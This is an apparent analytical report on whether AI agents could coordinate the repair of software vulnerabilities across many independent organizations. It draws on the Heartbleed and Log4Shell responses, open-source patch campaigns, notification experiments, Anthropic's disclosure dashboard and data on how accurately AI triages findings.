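# Could AI coordinate the repair of software flaws across thousands of independent organizations?

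## What mass remediation involves

Mass remediation is the repair of one or more software flaws across independent organizations. A hospital, a bank, a water utility and a two-person web shop may all run the same faulty program, but nobody has the authority to order all four to fix it. AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to act on someone's behalf, can now read code, write fixes and operate computers. In 2026 it became a practical question whether they could also arrange repairs across thousands of organizations without breaking systems or doing more than the systems' owners allow.

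A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A patch changes the software to remove the vulnerability, while a mitigation leaves the flaw in place but blocks or limits the attack, for instance with a filter rule or by switching off a feature. Remediation covers everything needed to end a system's exposure: the patch or mitigation, its installation, and a check that it worked.

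### The repair chain

Suppose an open-source library for unpacking compressed files contains a flaw, and a few hundred products use the library, from web servers to hospital scanners. The process starts when someone finds the flaw. The finder may be an outside researcher, an employee of a software company, an AI model that either of them runs, or an attacker. The finder alone decides whom to tell. An attacker tells nobody, so defenders start work only when somebody notices the attack.

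Next, somebody has to show that the flaw is real. If the library is written in C, which leaves memory handling to the programmer, this can be as easy as feeding it a crafted file and seeing whether it crashes. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), guidance written for Google's incident-response consultancy Mandiant, explains that AI agents do well when a test gives such a clear result. They do worse on flaws such as authorization bypasses, because confirming one requires knowing who should be able to see what, and the code rarely records that. If an agent's attack produces no clear result, the agent cannot tell whether it imagined the flaw or built the test badly. A malformed input may also crash an unrelated process, which can be mistaken for confirmation of the flaw.

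The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainer or to a clearinghouse. The maintainer is the person or team that looks after the library and decides which changes enter it. A clearinghouse collects reports, checks and ranks them, and passes them on. Under coordinated disclosure, those who can fix the flaw learn of it first and the public learns of it later, on an agreed date. The period of secrecy before that date is called the embargo. The maintainer first triages the reports, which means checking whether they are real, merging duplicates and deciding the order of work. Reports can wait a long time at this stage. Czarniak warns corporate security teams that language models produce findings much faster than engineers can triage them, and most volunteer projects have fewer engineers than those teams do.

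The maintainer writes or accepts a patch, judges when it is good enough, and releases it. A hurried patch may miss part of the flaw or break programs that relied on the old behavior. The release also helps attackers, since anyone can compare the old code with the new and see where the flaw was.

Upstream is the project whose developers write the code, and downstream is everyone who builds on it or runs it. The scanner's manufacturer is between the library and the hospital. It has to take up the new version, rebuild and test its own product, and ship its own update, and it decides whether and when to do so. It may not know that its product contains the library, or it may have stopped supporting the model the hospital still uses. Until the manufacturer ships an update, the hospital can only apply mitigations.

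Installing a patch is up to whoever owns or runs the machine. The staff have to know that the machine exists and what is on it, and company records of this are often out of date. They have to test the patch against everything else that runs there, then wait for a change window, an agreed period in which they may alter a live system. Daniel Bechenea of the firm Pentest-Tools, interviewed in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, said that software vendors' progress in producing patches does not help recipients deploy them faster.

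The last step is verification. A server can have the new file on disk but keep running the old code from memory until someone restarts it. A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's investigations of the previous year, describes a backdoor called BRICKSTORM that attackers plant on network appliances (Kutscher, 2026). It routinely survives standard remediation and reboots, and intruders using it have stayed for nearly 400 days.

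By this point the finder, the maintainer, the manufacturer and the hospital have each made a decision that the others could not make for them. The coordination problem is that a few hundred manufacturers and tens of thousands of hospitals must each make their own decisions.

### Three meanings of "coordinate"

A coordinator is the person, body or AI system that arranges the work of several organizations. Its role can vary widely. It might pass on information, such as that a scanner contains the faulty library, that a patch exists, or that attackers are already using the flaw. It might schedule work that others carry out, so that a hospital's main site updates on Tuesday and its backup site on Thursday, after the manufacturer has finished testing. Or it might change systems directly by logging in, installing the patch and restarting the machine.

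Competence at one of these tasks is weak evidence of competence at another, because the mistakes differ. A wrong notice about an affected product wastes somebody's afternoon, provided that somebody checks it. A wrong schedule can take down a main system and its backup on the same night. A wrong change can stop a machine before anyone has looked at it. But handling information also carries its own risk, because nobody can take back embargoed details once they leak, and a list of hospitals that have yet to patch is as useful to an attacker as to a coordinator.

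The authority an agent needs also depends on the task. An agent acts for a principal, the person or organization whose instructions it must follow, and works inside a permission boundary, a limit set by rules and enforced by technical means. An agent that sends notices needs almost no access to the hospital's machines, while one that installs patches needs credentials that would also let it do many other things.

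Practitioners already draw roughly this line. Bechenea told ITPro that AI can match patches to affected machines and put the most urgent items first. Czarniak accepts using AI to speed up triage and recommend policy, but would limit automated containment and incident response to well-defined workflows that staff have already tested. Dave Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). These are experienced people's judgments rather than measurements. They leave room for an arrangement in which an AI decides when to make a change and conventional software, which does the same thing every time, makes it.

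### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Time-to-exploit is the number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation of the flaw. Google's threat researchers put the average at 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher estimates an average of minus 7 days for 2025, meaning that exploitation began a week before the patch was released.

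The average time-to-exploit covers only the flaws that attackers chose to use, because a flaw that nobody exploits has no time-to-exploit. It also does not measure AI's effect, since it rests on cases from 2025, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Prompt patching can still help when the average is negative. In one 2025 case that Help Net Security recounts, at least two groups of attackers exploited Microsoft's SharePoint server software before the patches came out, and three more did so afterwards. Owners who installed the patches at once could have kept the later groups out.

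AI models find flaws that people had missed. Once a patch is released, they can help an attacker work backwards from it to an exploit, which used to take scarce expertise. By spring 2026 models could also string many steps of an attack together. In UK AI Security Institute tests cited by ITPro, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. No model had managed it before Mythos. Keeping such models away from attackers gives defenders only limited time. iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* reported that Australia's signals agency had pointed to research in which cheap models with downloadable weights reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries, and had concluded that defenders can no longer count on a lead of many months.

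The warning in that headline came on 1 May 2026 from Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer. Whitehouse, quoted in Computer Weekly, defined a "patch wave" as a rush of updates across every layer of an organization's technology to address newly disclosed vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”* attributed the wave partly to vendors, which had early access to the strongest models and were using them to fix old flaws in their own products. Whitehouse called this a "forced correction" of technical debt, the accumulated problems from years of shortcuts in building software. The NCSC advised organizations to update by default, with exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*.

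In September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months with no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, however, the NCSC had reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were combining freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. They worked faster and searched more exhaustively than people without such tools, and their attacks cost little to run.

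However, none of the weaknesses they used was new, and the NCSC judged that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Its examples include a forgotten key and an unprotected interface, neither of which a patch would fix. The November report is therefore good evidence that attackers now exploit delay and neglect more quickly, but weaker evidence that supplying patches faster would have stopped them.

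### A hard case: post-quantum cryptography

The chain above includes a patch, but some repairs, such as the move to post-quantum cryptography, do not. Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open line, and lets a device check who signed its software. A large enough quantum computer could break the methods that most systems use for this. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with methods that researchers believe would withstand such an attack.

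On 2 December 2026, the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, and two other federal cyber offices said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but wanted industry and government to upgrade quickly. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, noted that the NSA did not specify which systems were affected, though eight large technology companies backed the faster move. Outside experts told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still upgrade quickly.

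The work owners have to do is very different from installing an update. In a press release of the same day, the NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to list every place where they depend on cryptography, assess the risk, and then triage and implement. Some devices check their own firmware with a method fixed in the hardware, so the remedy may be to buy a new device. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agency suggests in its guidance using longer keys for the older methods where an upgrade has to wait, which is a mitigation in the terms above.

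This case resembles mass remediation in that many organizations share the weakness and no one has authority over all of them. Standards bodies have published the new methods, but no single party can release a patch that repairs everyone's machines. The case fits the definition less well in two respects. A vulnerability is something an attacker can use, and nobody has publicly shown a practical attack on these systems, so the flaw is mostly a future one. Remediation ends when the system is no longer exposed, but the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and upgrading the system does not protect messages they have already copied.

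The migration to post-quantum cryptography is still worth keeping in the definition because it shows coordination without a patch. Both ends of a connection have to support the new method before either can drop the old one, so the order of work matters a great deal. The White House's *M 26 15 Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026) makes each federal agency responsible for the systems it owns or operates, while national security systems follow separate rules. Forrester's *New Executive Order Makes PQC Migration A Multiyear Operational Program* warns that dependencies between the two groups of systems can go unmanaged because each side assumes the other owns them.

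Sources disagree even on the deadline. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that a June executive order brought it forward from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin give 2035 for the whole federal migration, with 2030 and 2031 applying to the most important systems. Their account is more detailed and would explain Otto's date. An AI would help if it accurately tracked such facts for thousands of organizations and worked out the order in which they must migrate. But even with permission to change systems directly, it could not get past the first device that needed replacing.

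### The argument in five premises

The case for handing mass remediation to AI rests on five premises:

1. Coordination and installation, more than discovery, now limit the pace of repair.
2. AI can do the coordinating well.
3. AI can stay within the authority that its principals give it.
4. People or software can catch its mistakes and undo them before they spread.
5. Enough reluctant organizations will take part.

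An AI that changes systems directly needs all five. An AI that only passes on information needs less, because staying within its authority mostly means keeping secrets, and its errors, other than leaks, are easy to correct. Someone could therefore oppose letting AI agents patch hospital systems overnight and still want an AI to tell hospitals what to patch.

Two sources give some support to the claim about where the bottleneck lies. One is Bechenea's remark about recipients. The other is NCSC guidance, reported in Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*, that finding flaws with AI is effective only where an organization has the processes and resources to deal with the findings. However, Bechenea's firm sells security products, and neither source measures how long each step takes. The time-to-exploit figure is evidence against the claim. If attackers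 are using a flaw a week before its patch exists, the bottleneck for that flaw was in discovery and repair upstream, and coordination among the owners could not have produced a patch to install. The claim best fits flaws that defenders find first, which are the ones a patch wave brings.

Catching mistakes in time depends largely on two older practices. In a staged release, a change goes to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if nothing breaks. A rollback returns a system to its state before the change. Both take time, during which an attacker who has the exploit can use it against any unpatched machine.

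Reluctance is a different kind of obstacle because better AI does not obviously remove it. A laggard, an organization that stays exposed long after a fix is available, may have a good reason, such as a machine that cannot be stopped, or may not be paying attention. Either way, some of the harm falls on others, because attackers can use one compromised network to reach the next. Economists call this an externality, and it gives other organizations a stake in a decision they do not control.

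## What past patch campaigns achieved

Companies, volunteers and researchers have run large repair campaigns for more than a decade. Their results can be used to test the claim that coordination and installation limit the pace of repair more than discovery does. The results are hard to interpret because the organizers counted different things, and several used the same word, "patched", for what they had counted.

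A patch campaign can count the owners it reached, the fixes it offered, the fixes owners accepted, or the systems that are no longer exposed. Reaching an owner means that a warning got to somebody responsible for the system. In open-source software, the fixes offered are usually pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code that its maintainers can merge or turn down. Only the count of systems no longer exposed matches remediation as defined above.

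The numbers usually shrink from one stage of a campaign to the next, but not in any fixed ratio. One merged fix may protect thousands of systems if it is in a popular library, though only once manufacturers and hospitals downstream adopt it, or none if it is in an abandoned student project. Owners also repair systems that no campaign reached, so a fall in exposure is not necessarily due to the campaign.

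### Heartbleed: a fast start and a long tail

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. An attacker could send a server a malformed request and receive up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, which might include passwords or the server's private encryption key. The OpenSSL project published the flaw and a patch on 7 April 2014. Researchers could measure exposure unusually well because they could send any server a harmless version of the request and tell from the reply whether it was vulnerable.

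Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable. All but five of the top 100 sites were safe within a day, and all of the top 500 within two. When the researchers began their own scans at that point, 11.5% of the encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable. By 4 June the figure had fallen to 3.1%, with nearly all of the drop in the first two or three weeks.

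The slowdown was visible in the first week. Kudelski Security (2014) scanned the public internet daily from 10 to 13 April and counted 1,762,470, 1,598,619, 1,501,848 and 1,465,879 vulnerable machines. The number fell by 9.3%, 6.1% and 2.4% from one day to the next. At a steady 9.3% a day, owners would halve the remaining number every week, while at 2.4% halving it would take about four weeks. The weekend may explain part of the slowdown, since the last scan fell on a Sunday. But a falling daily rate also produces a long tail of vulnerable machines. Owners who are quick and able to act finish early, and those left are slower on average.

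The vulnerable share of all encrypted web servers also dropped suddenly, from 4.6% to 2.6% between 22 and 23 April. Durumeric and colleagues traced the drop to a few hosting companies that had patched in bulk. Two weeks earlier, ten networks had contained more than half of the vulnerable machines but under 9% of all encrypted servers. A coordinator that persuaded those ten networks to patch would have achieved more than one that wrote to thousands of small sites.

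Some machines stayed vulnerable because their administrators had no way to patch them at the time, not because they were slow to act. The researchers judged this to be true of many embedded devices, such as printers, firewalls and network storage boxes, which made up 56% of the 588,686 vulnerable machines in a scan on 24 April.

Even the 3.1% makes the repair look more complete than it was. Because the flaw could leak a server's private key, a careful owner also had to generate a new key, get a new certificate (the file used to verify the site's identity) and revoke the old certificate. Within a month, owners had patched 73% of the machines that were vulnerable on 9 April. But only about 10% of the vulnerable sites got a new certificate in that month, and 14% of those reused the old key, so the new certificate did not make them safer. A scanner that looked only for the flaw would have passed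 a patched site even if an attacker already had its key.

### Log4Shell: no list of who was exposed

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to record their activity. An engineer at Alibaba reported it privately on 24 November 2021, and someone else made it public before the fix was ready. The main official account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The board was a US government body set up to study major cyber incidents, and this was its first case.

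Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages. No list existed of the products that contained it or the organizations that ran them, so vendors and owners spent the crucial first days finding out whether they had it. One federal cabinet department reported spending 33,000 hours responding to the flaw on its own networks, about sixteen years of full-time work for one person. Meanwhile, researchers found more flaws in Log4j, which the board links to confusion and "patching fatigue" among defenders.

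The missing list also explains why Log4Shell has no repair curve comparable to Heartbleed's. Nobody knew the total number of exposed systems, so any figure for the share repaired covers only the systems that some vendor or scanner saw. The board judged the flaw "endemic" and expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer, but it did not try to estimate an end date from such data.

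As far as the board could tell, attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted. It was not very confident of this, since many organizations keep no records of such attacks and reporting is mostly voluntary. Still, the known harm by mid-2022 was less than the number of systems that remained exposed would suggest.

Log4Shell is good evidence for one part of the premise, that a lack of information slows repair. Once the fix existed, much of the delay came from people not knowing where the component was. According to the board, the organizations that responded best already understood their own use of Log4j and had the staff and procedures to act on it, but few organizations were in that position.

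### Sending fixes to open-source projects

Campaigners who can see the vulnerable code can send a fix instead of a warning. A Google employee began sending fixes in March 2016 after noticing that several prominent open-source libraries still relied on a vulnerable version of Apache Commons Collections. Large companies had begun announcing five months earlier that the flaw affected them. Most of the fixes changed a single line. Google's *Operation Rosehub* (2017) recounts that a database search of the public code on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source projects, then found 2,600 projects that directly referenced a vulnerable version. About 50 Google staff volunteered and sent those projects pull requests within weeks.

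Inside Google, developers can use a tool called Rosie to change code that hundreds of teams own. Nothing similar existed for GitHub, where every project has its own maintainers, so the volunteers did the work by hand. Google published no count of how many maintainers merged the fix, so the campaign documents only the fixes offered. Even before language models, offering them took only fifty part-time volunteers and one database query.

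The security company Trellix automated nearly everything except quality control in its campaign to patch a flaw in Python's tarfile module, which unpacks archives. A crafted archive could overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Someone had reported the flaw in 2007, and Trellix estimated that it had since spread to 350,000 open-source projects. In January 2023 the company announced that it had patched 61,895 of them. But the process it describes ends when its software opens a pull request, which the project's owner could accept or reject.

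The 61,895 figure is best read as the number of fixes offered. PortSwigger's *More than 61,000 vulnerabilities patched and counting* repeats it but adds that project owners decided whether to accept the fixes. Tech Newsday's *Hundreds of thousands of applications at risk from unpatched Python bug*, published while the work was under way, described the target more carefully, saying that about 70,000 projects could be fixed if their maintainers accepted every request.

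Other campaigners did count how many of their fixes were accepted. Leitschuh (2022), whose talk on bulk fixes inspired the Trellix team, had sent pull requests to projects that downloaded their components over an unencrypted connection, which let attackers tamper with the components. GitHub Security Lab sent a fix for a flaw in networking code to nearly two thousand projects and reported how many had merged it after three days.

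Merge counts can also miss repairs. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) tracks how projects on Maven, the main distribution system for Java libraries, took up security fixes from the libraries they depend on. In 699 of 1,677 such adoptions, someone changed the code without a linked pull request or issue on GitHub. So a project that ignored a campaign's pull request may still have fixed the flaw.

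In a sample of cases from the same data that did have a request, projects adopted updates opened by bots in 9 days and those opened by developers in 89 days. This gap doesn't show that bots speed up adoption, because projects weren't randomly assigned to use them, and teams that set up an update bot probably patch faster anyway. The study uses the gap to make a narrower point, that researchers who track only bot requests see mainly the fastest adoptions.

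### Campaigns that used AI

*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) describes a campaign that was automated from search to fix. It targeted a snippet of web-server code that let visitors read files outside the public folder. Developers had been copying the snippet from forums and tutorials since about 2010. The researchers' software collected 40,546 candidate projects from GitHub, discarded those a code scanner cleared, then ran the rest in isolation and attacked them. The attack worked on 1,756. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote a fix for each, and the software checked that the program still ran and that the attack no longer worked. This produced 1,600 valid patches.

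The researchers gave the full details and a patch to only 464 projects. They skipped most of the unpopular and unmaintained ones, and they were wary of opening hundreds of public requests that attackers could also read. Of the 464 projects, 63 fixed the flaw, which is 14% of those fully informed and under 4% of those the researchers had shown to be vulnerable.

Private reports to 31 very popular projects did much better than public pull requests. The private channel can't be credited with the whole difference, since popular projects also have more people to read their mail. Maintainers closed 24 of the 433 pull requests without merging them. Four of these maintainers wrote their own fix, and two took the report for spam. Others replied that the code was only for testing or that the project was no longer maintained. Around 360 pull requests got no decision.

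Anthropic runs the largest campaign on record with a running count. It uses its Claude models, including Claude Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in open-source software. Outside security firms check many of the findings and write reports for the maintainers. According to Anthropic (2026), the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by 2 November 2026. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and acknowledged 3,635. The firms had not checked 3,225 of the reports, in some cases because maintainers asked for the raw findings, so these may include false alarms.

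The table compares the campaigns that sent fixes or reports to projects. None of its figures measures how many systems are no longer exposed.

| Campaign | Offered or reported | Accepted or patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Operation Rosehub | up to 2,600 projects | no count | unknown |
| Leitschuh, unencrypted downloads | 1,596 pull requests | roughly 640 | about 40% |
| GitHub Security Lab, networking flaw | 1,964 projects | 45, in 72 hours | 2% |
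| Trellix, tarfile | 61,895 projects | no count | unknown |
| Akhoundali and colleagues, pull requests | 433 projects | 50 | 12% |
| Akhoundali and colleagues, private reports | 31 projects | 13 | 42% |
| Anthropic, to 22 May 2026 | 1,596 findings | 97 | 6% |
| Anthropic, to 2 November 2026 | 5,087 findings | 629 | 12% |

The May figures come from a copy of Anthropic's dashboard preserved by Openwall (2026), a security mailing-list host. New reports kept arriving between the two Anthropic rows, so the share mixes old findings with new ones and the rows can't be read as points on a repair curve. They do allow a rough upper limit on repairs to the earlier findings. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 findings reported by May, only 39% of those findings would have had a patch more than five months later.

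That limit is approximate. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company later found many reported findings to be duplicates and stopped counting them, so the true number of early findings may be smaller. The company also misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. But the security firm VulnCheck found several entries where the patch seemed to predate the report, so the maintainer may have fixed the flaw independently. Under its published definition, Anthropic now counts only patches that landed after the report went out.

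In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some patches had gone unnoticed, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days have since passed for the May reports, so the overload looks more important now than it did then. Several maintainers had told Anthropic they were short of capacity, and some had asked it to report flaws more slowly, although serious flaws took only two weeks to patch on average.

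Businesses fixing their own code moved faster than open-source projects. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to these customers being able to change the code themselves, whereas an open-source fix usually has to wait for a volunteer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the product, and the two sets of flaws may differ in difficulty, but the explanation fits the other campaigns.

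Some evidence also suggests that maintainers respond better when they have asked for help. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a campaign that more than 30 open-source projects chose to join. By 22 June, its engineers had opened 64 public pull requests, and maintainers had merged 37 of the team's patches. The projects also got tests and features that their maintainers had been meaning to add. The sample is small and the projects volunteered, so the result is weak evidence about maintainers who never signed up.

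The premise is right that discovery no longer limits how fast AI-found flaws in open-source code get fixed, but the bottleneck comes earlier than it assumes. Most of these findings are still waiting for someone to check them or to write and accept a patch, so there is nothing yet for thousands of owners to install. How quickly owners install the 629 existing patches is unknown, and Anthropic cautions that a released patch may not be widely installed.

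### Experiments on notifying owners

Measuring the effect of notifying owners about vulnerable machines requires a control group, because owners would have repaired some of the machines anyway. Durumeric and colleagues ran a controlled experiment three weeks after Heartbleed became public. They looked up the registered contact for each machine that was still vulnerable, leaving out embedded devices and two large groups of addresses whose registered holders did not manage the machines. This left about 150,000 machines and some 4,600 contacts, or roughly thirty machines per contact.

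The researchers split the contacts at random into two groups. Group A got an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable machines, an explanation of the flaw and a link to a recovery guide. Group B served as the control until it got the same email on 7 May. They counted a contact as having reacted once at least one machine on its list was patched.

After a day, 20.6% of Group A had reacted, against 10.8% of Group B. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. The difference of 12.7 percentage points means the email prompted about one in eight contacts to start patching within that time. This is the 47% relative increase given in the researchers' summary. Both groups later levelled off at around 57%. Group B had also received the email by then, so the experiment cannot show whether a notice changes how many owners eventually act or only how soon they do.

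"Reacted" is also a generous measure, because a company that patched one machine out of thirty counted the same as one that patched all thirty. In the same study, the researchers retested machines on 1 May that had been vulnerable on 24 April and that they could still identify. Only 0.36% had become safe. This group included embedded devices and excluded any server that had changed its certificate, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a large share of contacts can react while the number of exposed machines hardly changes.

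Of the 2,308 contacts in Group A, 59 sent a human-written reply, and 54 of these were positive. Two questioned whether the scan was legal. Emails to 258 contacts bounced or otherwise failed. More than three quarters of the contacts never responded, but 59% of those had done at least some patching after three weeks, so a coordinator would have been wrong to treat silence as refusal in most cases.

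The seventeen contacts who filled in a short survey had all already known about Heartbleed and done something about it. When asked why some of their machines were still vulnerable, they most often answered that they did not control those machines directly or that their own scans had missed them. This group is tiny and self-selected, but its answers suggest that the list of machines was the useful part of the email, since they already knew about the flaw and didn't need another general warning.

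Heartbleed made the evening news, which few flaws do. In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues applied the same method to more obscure problems, notifying thousands of parties and comparing them with controls over several weeks. The problems included industrial control systems open to the internet, firewalls that failed to cover the newer version of internet addressing, and machines that attackers could use to amplify floods of traffic. The researchers varied which party they contacted, among other things.

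The early experiments had modest results. In *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues wrote that these experiments had helped a significant fraction of operators, but the vast majority of systems stayed unpatched. They then ran a further experiment on more than 24,000 domains to find out why notices did not achieve more. By then, the field's focus had shifted from whether owners should be notified to why notifying them so often fails.

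### How long organizations take to patch

The broadest current figures on patch installation come from the annual Data Breach Investigations Report by Verizon, the US telecoms company, published on 19 May 2026. Verizon looked at how more than 13,000 organizations handled flaws listed in the US government's catalog of those that attackers are known to use. The organizations fully remediated 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to the report as quoted by CyberScoop. The median time to a full patch rose from 32 days to 43.

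The 43 days is presumably the median for only the flaws that organizations finished fixing, since they fully fixed about a quarter of the total and so never reached half. That would leave out the worst delays. The 26% is a strict measure, because an organization that missed one machine in a hundred would presumably not count as having fully fixed the flaw. The Heartbleed experiment used nearly the opposite standard, under which one repaired machine was enough.

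Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so AI does not explain the decline. Volume may be part of the explanation, since CyberScoop reports that the number of such flaws facing the typical organization also jumped. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) writes that defenders do more each year and still fall behind. Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys, supplied more than a billion remediation records to the project over four years. Qualys sells software for managing vulnerabilities, but its records provide far more data than any single campaign.

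Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with software flaws, which ranked ahead of stolen credentials for the first time.

These numbers are the best support for the premise so far. The flaws were public, attackers were using them, and a government agency had listed them, so discovery was no longer the obstacle. But slow installation can have causes other than poor coordination between organizations. A hospital may need six weeks to test a patch and schedule its installation, for example. An agent able to do some of the hospital's testing would shorten that delay much more than a coordinator that only passes on information.

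### Which obstacles an agent could remove

Except in the court-ordered clean-ups covered in a later section, nobody in these campaigns had the power to install anything on an owner's machine. The campaigns therefore provide evidence about AI systems that find owners, warn them and offer fixes, but very little evidence about systems that log in and make changes. Most of the campaigns also dealt with one flaw at a time. Durumeric and colleagues wondered whether the response they got depended on Heartbleed's fame. In a patch wave, an owner might receive hundreds of notices a month, and no experiment has shown that the hundredth would prompt one contact in eight to act.

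Missing contact details are the easiest obstacle to address. About 11% of the emails to Group A failed to arrive, and Akhoundali and colleagues found no good way to reach maintainers securely in large numbers. An agent could search a project's security policy, its website and its hosting company's records, and try the next address when one fails. It could also spot cases like the ten networks that held half of the machines vulnerable to Heartbleed, and contact them first. This would raise the number of owners reached, but it wouldn't help projects that nobody maintains.

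AI looks just as promising for helping owners keep track of what they own, a problem that probably matters more. Not knowing what they owned delayed owners by weeks during Log4Shell, and it was one of the two main explanations in the Heartbleed survey. An agent working inside an organization, with permission to read its systems, could keep the inventory current and search it as soon as a notice arrives. Outsiders can do this only for machines that respond over the public internet.

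Distrust could get worse if strangers' agents send more messages, and more fluent ones. Akhoundali and colleagues were accused of spamming even though they used a personal account with a good reputation, and they found that opening hundreds of requests from one account drew hostility. According to Anthropic, maintainers in 2026 were also receiving a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports. An agent that works for the recipient is in a better position because it can reproduce the reported attack on a test copy and tell the recipient whether the claim is true, without either of them having to trust the sender.

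The evidence on lack of staff is the most mixed. Some maintainers told Akhoundali and colleagues that they would welcome a ready-made fix because they had no time to write one. Yet most of those who got one did nothing with it. Somebody still had to read the patch, judge whether it would break anything, and take responsibility for releasing it. The queue in Anthropic's campaign should shorten if AI can do the reading and testing well enough for maintainers to rely on it. Otherwise, making patches easier to write will lengthen the queue.

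An agent can help least when the owner has no fix to install or no right to install it. Several of the Heartbleed contacts were responsible for addresses where other people ran the machines, and an agent acting for those contacts would have had no more authority than they did. If the manufacturer of a printer or firewall had not yet released an update, the best advice in April 2014 was to disconnect the device, filter its traffic or replace it. An agent could have given every owner that advice on the same afternoon, but each owner would still have had to decide whether they could do without the device.

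## Deciding what to fix first

Most organizations have more flaws than they have time to fix. In Verizon's data, they fully fixed only about a quarter of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, so it matters a great deal which ones they choose. Maintainers face the same choice earlier, when they decide which reports to read.

Triage involves four questions: whether the reported flaw is real, whether somebody has already reported it, how severe it is in general, and how urgent it is to fix on a particular organization's machine. Anyone with the code and a test machine can try to confirm a flaw, and anyone who can see the earlier reports can look for duplicates. General severity depends on what the flaw lets an attacker do. Only local priority requires knowledge of the organization, such as whether outsiders can reach the machine and what would stop working if the machine failed.

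Spotting duplicates is hard because finders keep their reports secret during an embargo. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* describes an OpenSSL flaw that the security company AISLE had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Published records can also mislead. Most public flaws get a standard identifier called a CVE number, but Anthropic's dashboard lists a single finding in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, under two CVE numbers. This could be one flaw numbered twice or two flaws reported as one, and an agent that merged reports by number alone would miss the connection.

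### How well AI does at triage

Anthropic's dashboard is the best public evidence on AI triage because outside security firms checked a large sample of the model's findings. For triage, the dashboard's definitions matter more than the totals used in the previous section to measure repair. The table lists the definitions with the counts for 2 November 2026.

| Step | Findings | What the count covers |
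|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | every distinct crash or suspected flaw, before any check |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | a sample that favors serious flaws |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | real flaws, including duplicates and ones the maintainer won't fix |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 1,862 after a firm's review, 3,225 without one |
| Patched upstream | 629 | fixes that maintainers released after the report |

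The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed. This figure shows only whether flaws are real, since Anthropic's glossary counts a duplicate as a true positive. It doesn't cover the 63% of reports that went out without a firm's review. It also may not hold for the roughly 31,600 candidates the firms haven't reviewed, because they didn't pick their sample at random.

The model was much less reliable at judging severity. By 22 May, the firms (and in a few cases Anthropic itself) had assessed 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. According to Anthropic, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and high or critical in severity. About 28% were therefore real but less serious than the model had rated them. A maintainer who worked through the findings in the model's order would often fix a moderate flaw before a more serious one.

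Garrity points out that the ledger gives severity ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer without the measurements behind them, so outsiders can't tell why the model's ratings run high or whether the three parties used the same scale. The May figures also cover only findings that the model rated high or critical, so they don't show how many dangerous flaws it marked as minor. Underrating a flaw is the more worrying mistake for a defender, because nobody will look at that finding soon.

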